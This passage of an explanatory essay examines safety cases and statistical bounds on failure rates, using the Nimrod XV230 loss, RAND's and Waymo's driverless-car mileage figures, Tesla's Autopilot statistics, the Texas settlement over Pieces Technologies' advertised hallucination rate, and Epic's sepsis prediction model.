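If the leak rate applied to a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or about 3,400 aircraft constantly in the air. If it applied to each coupling, and an aircraft had 500 of them, the RAF would still have needed about seven Nimrods constantly in the air. A maintenance engineer could have corrected the leak rate, and a crew member could have corrected the statement about the duct.

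Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But it had no permanent refuelling equipment for much of that time, and the years without it provided no evidence about overflows during refuelling. Haddon-Cave's speech to the *Piper 25* conference mentions that the RAF had also begun to use the aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s. There had been more recent warnings, too. Fuel had escaped from the valve during earlier refuelling and re-entered the fuselage further back, and in November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

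Haddon-Cave also blamed the MOD's organisation. Its logistics branch was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years, and he thought this pressure had distracted people from airworthiness. He concluded that a competent safety case would still have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

### Shorter cases that look for risk

Many of Haddon-Cave's criticisms applied to military safety cases in general. The reports were too long, partly to justify invoices and to give them a "thud factor". They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The MOD routinely paid outside consultants to write them, and some of these consultants might never have seen the aircraft. Staff who operated Nimrods at RAF Kinloss did not know that the original Nimrod safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

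He recommended bringing the work in-house and renaming the documents "Risk Cases", which should be succinct, accessible, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk. He also wanted an independent authority for military airworthiness. The UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) reports that the Defence Secretary told MPs in December 2009 that the government would create one. The nuclear regulator, ONR, now lists the Nimrod shortcomings in an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

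The Military Aviation Authority still uses the term "safety case" rather than the new name. It also found that safety cases were still too often just collections of evidence, with nothing connecting the evidence to a claim. The consultants' fees for a second Nimrod safety case were more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

Sujan et al. (2016) reached a similar view to Haddon-Cave's after reviewing safety cases in six British industries. They suggest that healthcare organisations use safety cases to set out risks, rather than to prove to a regulator that a service is acceptably safe.

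### Does arguing for safety mislead people?

Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, has criticised safety cases in several papers, including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies. People arguing that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports their claim and overlook evidence against it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

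The Nimrod team fits the description closely, because its members thought they were documenting something they already knew. Haddon-Cave made much the same complaint when he called safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies.

It is harder to show that safety cases produce more of this bias than other methods do. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one participant attributes to Leveson the claim that people are more likely to wrongly conclude that a system is safe when they argue that it is safe than when they work through a checklist of specific precautions. But a message in the same discussion reports no difference between assessors of safety cases and assessors in civil aviation, and adds that some companies submit the same case for the same equipment to both. In another thread, Ladkin (2014) asked why civil aviation's assessors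 did not suffer badly from the bias if it was such a big problem.

The 737 MAX suggests that confirmation bias can also occur without a British-style safety case, since the FAA accepted Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond. The bias is therefore a good reason to distrust an unchallenged safety case, but not to prefer a checklist.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, take the objection about bias seriously. They reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that developers only ever write a safety case at the end of a project. They also say that for most safety activities, including safety cases, nobody has established whether they work or are worth their cost.

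The question is hard to answer because major accidents are rare. Suppose an industry has had one every ten years on average, and then its regulator introduces safety cases. Even if they made no difference, there would be a 5% chance of no major accident in the next 30 years. The industry would therefore need about 30 years without one to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen at all. If safety cases halved the rate, the chance of 30 years without a major accident would still be only 22%. And if the industry did go that long without one, the cause might be better equipment or more frequent inspections. The US Navy's submarine programme provides clearer evidence only because the Navy had been losing a submarine every three years.

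### Looking for ways the argument could fail

Some engineers respond to bias by requiring the people who write a safety case to look for reasons its argument might fail, called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not support the claim, but leaves open whether the claim is true.

An auditor with a checklist would probably approve the hospital's generator, because the staff test it every month, the log is complete and a manager has signed it. But suppose someone instead asks how the generator could pass every test and still leave the theatres without power. A technician explains that the theatres stay on mains electricity during the tests, because nobody wants to interrupt an operation. The tests start the engine but never use the switch that connects the generator to the theatres. This explanation is an undercutting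 defeater, because it shows that the log's 60 entries, though accurate, establish only that the engine starts. If the technician remembered the switch jamming during a real power cut, that would be a rebutting defeater.

The hospital could answer the defeater by testing the switch when the theatres are empty, or reduce the danger by installing a second switch. It could also record the problem as a residual doubt, a risk it knowingly accepts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that assessors then ignore the doubt when they weigh the evidence. A reader therefore needs to see the list of accepted doubts as well as the verdict.

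In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two of the first people to propose structured safety cases, presented a stricter method that makes defeaters, or reasons to doubt an argument, central. Writers of a safety case build the argument from five standard types of block, each with conditions on its use. Where possible, every step must be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be too. The writers search systematically for defeaters and record how they answered each one. They may treat the top-level claim as justified only when no remaining doubt would overturn it.

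The hospital's argument fails the deductive test. All three supporting claims could be true and a power cut could still harm a patient, because the theatre lights have no batteries and might go out while a surgeon is making an incision. To repair the argument, the hospital would have to state that it has identified every way a power cut could cause harm, a claim people could then challenge. Kelly warned about a similar gap in real safety cases, where writers claim to have dealt with "all identified hazards" and refer the reader to a list. The danger may come from a hazard missing from that list, as it did when the Nimrod team overlooked the valve.

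Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, count hazard analysis among the most difficult and failure-prone parts of safety engineering. They trace modern aircraft accidents to safety requirements that did not cover all the hazards, and say that none came from a failure to check that the system met its requirements.

Searching for defeaters would have helped the Nimrod team only if they had been willing to look. Anyone who asked whether the fire suppression system could fail might have gone to inspect it and found that it did not exist. But an adviser who signs reports without reading them could sign a list of defeaters in the same way. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies the defeaters in published safety cases to guide people searching for them, but its usefulness to engineers is still untested. Engineers may also treat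 its categories as a checklist and stop thinking.

### When a safety case contains a bound

A safety case contains a bound on failure when one of its claims sets a limit and the evidence supports that limit under stated conditions. The hospital's claim about fuel comes close, because a full tank will last at least eight hours if the generator burns fuel no faster than it did when the hospital measured it.

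The original 60 tests put a bound only on the chance that the engine fails to start. If the hospital ran 60 new tests that included the switch, and all of them succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the chance of the theatres staying without power would be about 5%, or one power cut in 20. Lowering it to 1% would take 300 successful tests, or 25 years of monthly testing. A statement that engineers service the generator on schedule describes their effort, and no number of service records will provide a failure rate.

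A number in a safety case does not necessarily bound the risk. The RAF's own maintenance records contradicted the Nimrod team's apparent bound of one coupling leak in a million flying hours.

Safety case writers often do not try to quantify their confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that they may answer the defeaters and then describe their confidence simply as "adequate". Bloomfield and Rushby do not say how much evidence is enough, so practitioners must set their own threshold. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement.

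Other researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence a whole argument deserves. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report, found little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results. Their proponents usually offer an example in which the answer looks plausible, without running an experiment or checking past cases. A calculated confidence of 95% in the hospital's safety case would mean much less than the 95% confidence from its 60 tests, because there is no record of how often arguments with that rating turn out to be right.

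## Driverless cars: miles driven, crash rates and what they can show

Outsiders can check safety claims about driverless taxis against crash and mileage data, whereas only insiders could have checked the Nimrod safety case against the RAF's maintenance records. Operators must report crashes to the US government, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, also publishes how far its cars drive. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is enough to put a bound on how often they are in crashes that injure people, but not yet on how often they are in fatal ones.

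### The 275-million-mile calculation

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety by driving alone. They wrote the report for RAND, a US research organisation. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet has no deaths at all, the zero-failure formula gives the distance needed to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that:

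n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 274 million miles. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 test cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers usually takes much longer. If they were 20% safer, they would have about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with about 54 for human drivers. But a count that averages 43 often comes out six or seven higher or lower by chance, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to pass a test at 95% confidence, and the fleet would fail half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, it would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars 518 years. If the cars were only 5% safer, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles, because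 halving the gap roughly quadruples the required mileage.

These distances are so long because the improvements are modest. If the cars' true death rate were a fifth of the human rate, a fleet would have about an 87% chance of passing a test that allowed no more than two deaths in 578 million miles.

Lorenzo Strigini, whose criticism of the one-in-a-billion aircraft requirement appears above, agrees with RAND's conclusion as long as neither the car nor the way it is used changes while the miles accumulate (message quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*).

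Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough miles to prove their cars safe before releasing them. Waymo has not refuted this, because it released its cars first and collected most of its evidence while carrying passengers. It now has more than 4,000 robotaxis, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, and they drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026.

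### Injuries, serious injuries and deaths

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The approximate counts and upper bounds below follow from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Human rate per million miles | 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate |
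|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 1.61 | 0.36 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 3.77 | 0.76 |

Even at the upper bound, Waymo's cars would have about one serious-injury crash every 35 million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" if the report does not arrive in time. If three more cases turned out to be serious, the upper bound would still be about a fifth of the human rate.

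Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of crash better than others. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of its injury crashes. The totals include crashes that other drivers caused, and a car has limited ways to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its 271 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but they include at least one fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. With one fatal crash in that distance, the 95% upper bound is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, and with two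 it is 2.3. Both are above RAND's human average of 1.09, which is a rough yardstick because it covers every type of road and vehicle. If there was only one fatal crash, Waymo would have to reach 435 million miles without another to bring the bound down to 1.09.

The human average includes deaths that the drivers involved did nothing to cause, so a comparison with that average should count the motorcyclist's death against Waymo. Anyone who removes such deaths from Waymo's record has to remove them from the human average too.

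Waymo has also studied deaths by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replacing one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer of the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers have now. The simulations cannot reveal new kinds that only a driverless car would have, because they reconstruct only crashes between human drivers.

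### Which human drivers?

The comparison depends on the human benchmark as much as on Waymo's cars. Human drivers are in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. A fleet with a rate of 3 would look safer than the human average across all of Waymo's cities but would be worse than human drivers in Phoenix. Waymo therefore uses police and mileage records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage records for human drivers are annual averages.

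Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. The national rate in 2022 was 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo's record counts each Waymo car in a crash, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make the company look nearly twice as bad as it should.

Official records also miss many crashes involving human drivers. US officials estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, while Waymo has to report even light contact. Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this. In September 2026 it announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, assuming that each of the 841 injury crashes it had apparently prevented would have hurt at least one person. Without the correction, the number of prevented crashes falls to about 513, and the estimated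 reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to 74%. Some correction is clearly right, but this one is a national estimate that may not fit Waymo's cities, and it has no confidence interval. The cars very probably prevented hundreds of injuries, but "at least 841" is too strong a claim.

Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, as well as people in old cars with poor safety equipment. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. The age of the cars seems to matter little. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than the newest ones. No comparable figure exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

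Waymo's researchers have published comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. The current figures apply the same methods to newer data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, provides an outside check. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that its researchers read 736 federal reports of crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of the crashes they judged reportable while driving without a human, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the resulting rates at 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

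IIHS found that Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than the human rate, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. But the results for all reportable crashes varied by city, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS decided for itself which crashes to count, but it had to use Waymo's mileage figures. It could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because they don't have to disclose their mileage.

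### New software and new cities

Waymo combines crash data from every software version it has used. It says that studies of other safety technologies, such as automatic braking, do the same, and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Pooling is fine for measuring the service's record so far, but it is less useful for judging a version installed last week.

After a software update, Waymo's fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show, at 95% confidence, that the new version was no worse than human drivers in that respect. If the whole fleet ran the new version, that would take less than four weeks at the pace of spring 2026. The same check for deaths, against RAND's average, would take 16 months without a death, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then.

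Waymo's record in a new city can cover too few miles to show that its cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles without one. Human drivers would be expected to have about two over that distance, so a fleet with the same crash rate would have a 15% chance of having none. Waymo also reports a 100% reduction for Los Angeles, but over 67 million miles, and the chance there is below 1 in 10,000.

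The published comparison covers five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow, and excludes freeways. Clubic reports that Waymo operates in 15 US cities. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how the cars handle construction sites. A low injury rate on the streets of Phoenix does not show how high the rate could be in other cities, in snow, on unmapped roads, on freeways or at construction sites.

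Waymo uses a safety case and a set of acceptance criteria to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and treats the crash record as a later check on that decision. This order makes sense because a new version has no crash record until people are already riding in it.

### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla also publishes safety figures, but until recently most were for cars with a person at the wheel. Its Vehicle Safety Report for the third quarter of 2024 gave one crash per 7.08 million miles for drivers using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, compared with one per 1.29 million miles for Teslas driven without Autopilot and one per 670,000 miles or so for the average US car. Taken at face value, these figures imply that Autopilot made driving about ten times safer than average.

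The main objection is that people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile whoever is driving. A hypothetical car might crash once every 3 million miles on highways and once every 500,000 miles on city streets, with or without Autopilot. If drivers do 95% of their Autopilot miles on highways, they will crash once every 2.4 million Autopilot miles. If they do only 30% of their other miles on highways, they will crash once every 670,000 or so of those miles. Autopilot would then appear more than three times safer even though it had prevented no crashes.

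Tesla's figure describes the car and driver together, because no crash is recorded when Autopilot makes a mistake and the driver corrects it. Tesla also counted only crashes in which airbags or similar restraints deployed, while the national average included milder crashes. Teslas are also newer than the average car.

Tesla says that drivers who use its technology crash less often than those who do not. It counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, so the company cannot improve its record by having the software hand back control at the last moment. This rule does not account for differences between the roads where drivers use Autopilot and the roads where they don't. In November 2025 Tesla began publishing figures for its more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), with definitions of major and minor collisions. The clearer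 definitions help, but crash rates for a supervised system still cannot show how often the same car would crash with nobody supervising.

### Adding what engineers already know

RAND's calculation leaves out everything engineers learn about a car before it reaches the road. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge. An assessor assigns a starting probability to each possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as the miles accumulate. But when failures are rare or absent, the starting probabilities largely determine the answer, and few assessors can justify a complete set of them.

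*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the belief she can defend. The method then searches all the starting probabilities consistent with that belief and uses the ones that give the least favourable result.

Suppose she is 90% sure, before any road testing, that a car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than the human average. Under the least favourable reading, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 100 times lower and a 10% chance that it is just above the human average. This reading uses a rate just above average because a car slightly worse than a human driver can go undetected for longest. A far worse car would soon kill someone, so a clean record would quickly rule it out.

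Now the fleet drives 69 million miles without a death. A car 100 times safer than people would have a 99% chance of that record, and a car at the human rate would have a 47% chance. Her confidence that the car is at least as safe as the human average is now

(0.9 × 0.99) ÷ (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 95%

She has needed only a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles, but her 95%, unlike RAND's, is a degree of belief about this particular car. If she had started 80% sure, she would have needed 144 million miles. If she had started 50% sure, she would have needed 273 million, almost as many as RAND's figure.

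The saving in test miles depends on having no deaths during testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that earlier versions of the method, for systems such as reactor protection, assumed no failures in testing. Zhao and colleagues extend it to allow a few. After one death, the least favourable reading becomes that good cars are nearly perfect, which makes the death strong evidence that this car isn't one of them. If the lowest achievable rate is one death in 10¹⁵ miles, an illustrative figure from the same paper, the assessor who started 90% sure needs about 1.6 billion miles in total with no second death. If it is one in 100 billion miles, she needs about 710 million. Both are more than the 435 million required by the ordinary calculation, which uses no prior belief.

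The 90% would ideally come from the record of similar systems, as with claims that aircraft software is free of faults, but driverless cars have few predecessors. The machine-learning software that does the driving is also very hard to verify, so Zhao and colleagues place more hope in simpler backup systems that can bring the car to a safe stop. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, the method is likely to make testing feasible only when confidence is already fairly high. If an assessor took her 90% from a safety case like the Nimrod's, she would need fewer test miles, but the car would be no safer.

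### What regulators ask for

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve designs before sale, and its standards set no maximum crash rate for driving software. It can investigate and order recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The reporting order, which NHTSA amended in 2025, does not require companies to provide a safety case, a bound on failure or their mileage. NHTSA can therefore count a company's crashes but can't calculate its crash rate unless the company volunteers its mileage. If companies had to report mileage, IIHS could repeat its Waymo study for every operator.

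California also requires permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate ones for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment, and a taxi service also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission. For years the department also collected reports of disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues argue that a falling trend in disengagements is useful for planning but cannot support a safety claim. The revised rules that the department proposed in April 2025 would require a safety case and, for an ordinary car, at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage. That mileage is a process requirement, and meeting it would establish little about safety. Even 50,000 miles without a crash would show, at 95% confidence, only that the car crashes fewer than 60 times per million miles, compared with the IIHS figure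 of about four for human drivers.

Many other countries approve vehicles under shared United Nations rules. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general. It combines an audit of how the company manages safety with a safety case, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring after release. An assessor can compare these different kinds of evidence, as in the British nuclear regulator's two-legged approach, but the draft sets no numerical limit on crashes.

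Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots from spring 2026, and Waymo intends to operate in London. The standard is stricter than Waymo's benchmark, the average driver, but it has no numerical threshold. Setting one would be hard because police records do not include how many miles careful and competent drivers cover. Waymo has the same problem with its own model of an attentive, sober driver, which it can use in simulated emergencies but not to calculate a crash rate.

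## Clinical AI software: a vendor's published error rate and the Texas settlement

Outsiders can partly check Waymo's crash rates against police and federal records. Hospitals rarely have comparable records for the AI software they buy, and many vendors give them no failure rate at all. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records, did advertise a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination here is a statement that the patient's record does not support. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces and called its figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces maintained that its rate was correct, and the state did not publish its own.

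### The claim and the settlement

At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. The company had recently announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. At exactly that rate, about 54 of those summaries would have contained a critical hallucination.

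The state alleged that Pieces had made false and misleading statements about the accuracy and safety of its products. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for deceptive trade practices, but Pieces paid none, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). The two sides signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, so no court ruled on the allegations. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had accurately stated its hallucination rate. It also said the state's press release "dangerously misrepresents" the agreement, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*.

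The agreement requires Pieces to disclose what any metric it advertises means and how the company calculated it. Pieces must also tell hospitals about the product's intended uses, known or reasonably knowable risks, and any misuse that makes errors more likely. These duties last five years, although the state can end them after one year if Pieces asks. The agreement does not set a maximum error rate or require an independent assessment of the advertised rate. But a hospital that knows how the rate is defined and calculated can at least work out how much evidence would be needed to support it.

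### What the number would need behind it

Under the zero-failure formula, a vendor would have to check about 300,000 summaries correctly and find no severe hallucinations to show with 95% confidence that the severe hallucination rate is at most 1 in 100,000. If it found one, it would have to check about 470,000 in total.

Checking 300,000 summaries would take a lot of labor. Researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Mendel, a health AI company, found that a well-trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label the errors in one AI-written summary, Clinical Trials Arena reports. At that speed, checking them all would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 people working for a year. Someone looking only for severe errors could go faster, but even at ten minutes per summary, it would take 25 people a year.

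A vendor will therefore want software to do most of the checking. The same researchers tried Mendel's checker, Hypercube, which over-reported hallucinations but also caught some that the human experts had missed. Suppose such a checker screens all 300,000 summaries and wrongly flags 1% of them. Clinicians would then have to read about 3,000 summaries, which would take 4,600 hours at 92 minutes each. A vendor could manage that, but if the checker caught only a fifth of severe hallucinations, the bound would weaken to 5 per 100,000.

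The vendor could measure what share of errors the checker catches by planting known errors in some summaries. If the checker found all 300 planted errors, the vendor could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar errors. But real hallucinations may be subtler than planted ones. A slightly wrong dose of a drug the patient does take is harder to spot than a disease from someone else's record. The error rate estimated for 300,000 summaries would therefore depend on how closely the 300 planted errors resembled real ones.

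A hospital could cast doubt on the advertised rate much more easily than it could support it. If the claim is true, an audit of 1,000 randomly chosen summaries has at most a 1% chance of finding even one severe hallucination, so a single confirmed case would be good grounds for asking Pieces to explain. The audit would take less than one person-year. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the audit would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one case. Finding none would do little to confirm the claim, because it would show only that the rate is probably below about 300 per 100,000.

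### What counts as severe

A hospital can run such an audit only if it knows what to count. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter (2025) objects to treating hallucination as yes-or-no. A doctor may give the wrong treatment if a consultation summary wrongly says the patient was vomiting, but wrongly saying that the patient's wife was vomiting probably won't change the patient's care.

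Abridge, another company whose software writes clinical notes, calls an unsupported claim "major" if most clinicians would agree that, left uncorrected, it would most likely harm care. That is a reasonable definition, and publishing it lets others apply it. It also leaves out an error with a 30% chance of causing harm, and one that two reviewers in five consider dangerous. A vendor that had reviewed 100,000 summaries could truthfully advertise very different rates, as in this invented example:

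| What the vendor counts | Summaries out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Any unsupported statement | 2,000 |
| An unsupported statement about diagnosis or treatment | 200 |
| One that most reviewers think would probably cause harm | 10 |
| One that would probably cause harm and that the doctor failed to correct | 1 |

The last row measures the software and the doctor together, as Tesla's figures for supervised driving do. None of the rows includes omissions, such as a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy, because an omission is not a hallucination. Omissions can be more common than hallucinations. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, from a study in which clinicians labeled 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes.

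Their rates are per sentence. If a note has 20 sentences and the errors are independent, a 1.47% rate means that about a quarter of notes contain a hallucination. Pieces' advertised "<1 per 100,000", as the state quoted it, has no unit. Over 5.4 million summaries, the limit would be 54 severe hallucinations if the company meant summaries, or about 1,080 if it meant sentences and each summary has 20.

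A hospital that saw only the advertisement could not tell which of these claims Pieces was making. Pieces may still have had good answers to all this, and its error rate may be right.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic measured the model's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic's fact sheet reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

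Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospitalisations, or about 70 in every 1,000. The model caught about 23 of those 70 cases and raised 180 alerts, roughly seven in eight of which were false.

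Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so a small sample does not explain the gap between 0.63 and 0.76. Epic and the Michigan team had measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers nevertheless said that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

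The first version of the model used antibiotics among its inputs, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already suspected sepsis and prescribed them. A test that counts this as a successful prediction credits the model for the doctor's suspicion. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. A follow-up used only data from before patients received any treatment or tests for sepsis, and found that the model did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

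According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied in 2021 that its customers could see the model's formula and accuracy data. A customer hospital could therefore have tested the model itself, as Michigan did, but most people outside Epic's customer base could not. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external evaluations, so at least one evaluation matched the top of Epic's range, while another found that the model performed worse than chance.

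In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. This time an outside study supported the developer's figures. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86. The new version outperformed the old one at every site.

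The model had a good AUC but still raised many false alarms. When the hospitals set the alert level to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. The score needed to do this was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss many more patients. The 60% also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. At Michigan they were 30% of sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there, though doctors may have recognised some of these early cases without it.

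The definition of sepsis changes the result even when the model and patients stay the same. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts, so that it could not influence the doctors. They applied three standard definitions:

| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Cases found | AUC |
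|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the analysis used only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, a common step when they suspect sepsis. A vendor could truthfully quote either 0.94 or 0.75 for the same software.

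In August 2025, four years after the 2021 findings, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version, compared with 95 using the new one, according to Epic.

### What the FDA requires

The FDA asks for different evidence depending on the product:

| Product | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| New drug | Safety, and substantial evidence of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies |
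| Highest-risk device, such as an implanted pacemaker | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical data |
| Most other devices that need review | Substantial equivalence to a device already legally on sale |

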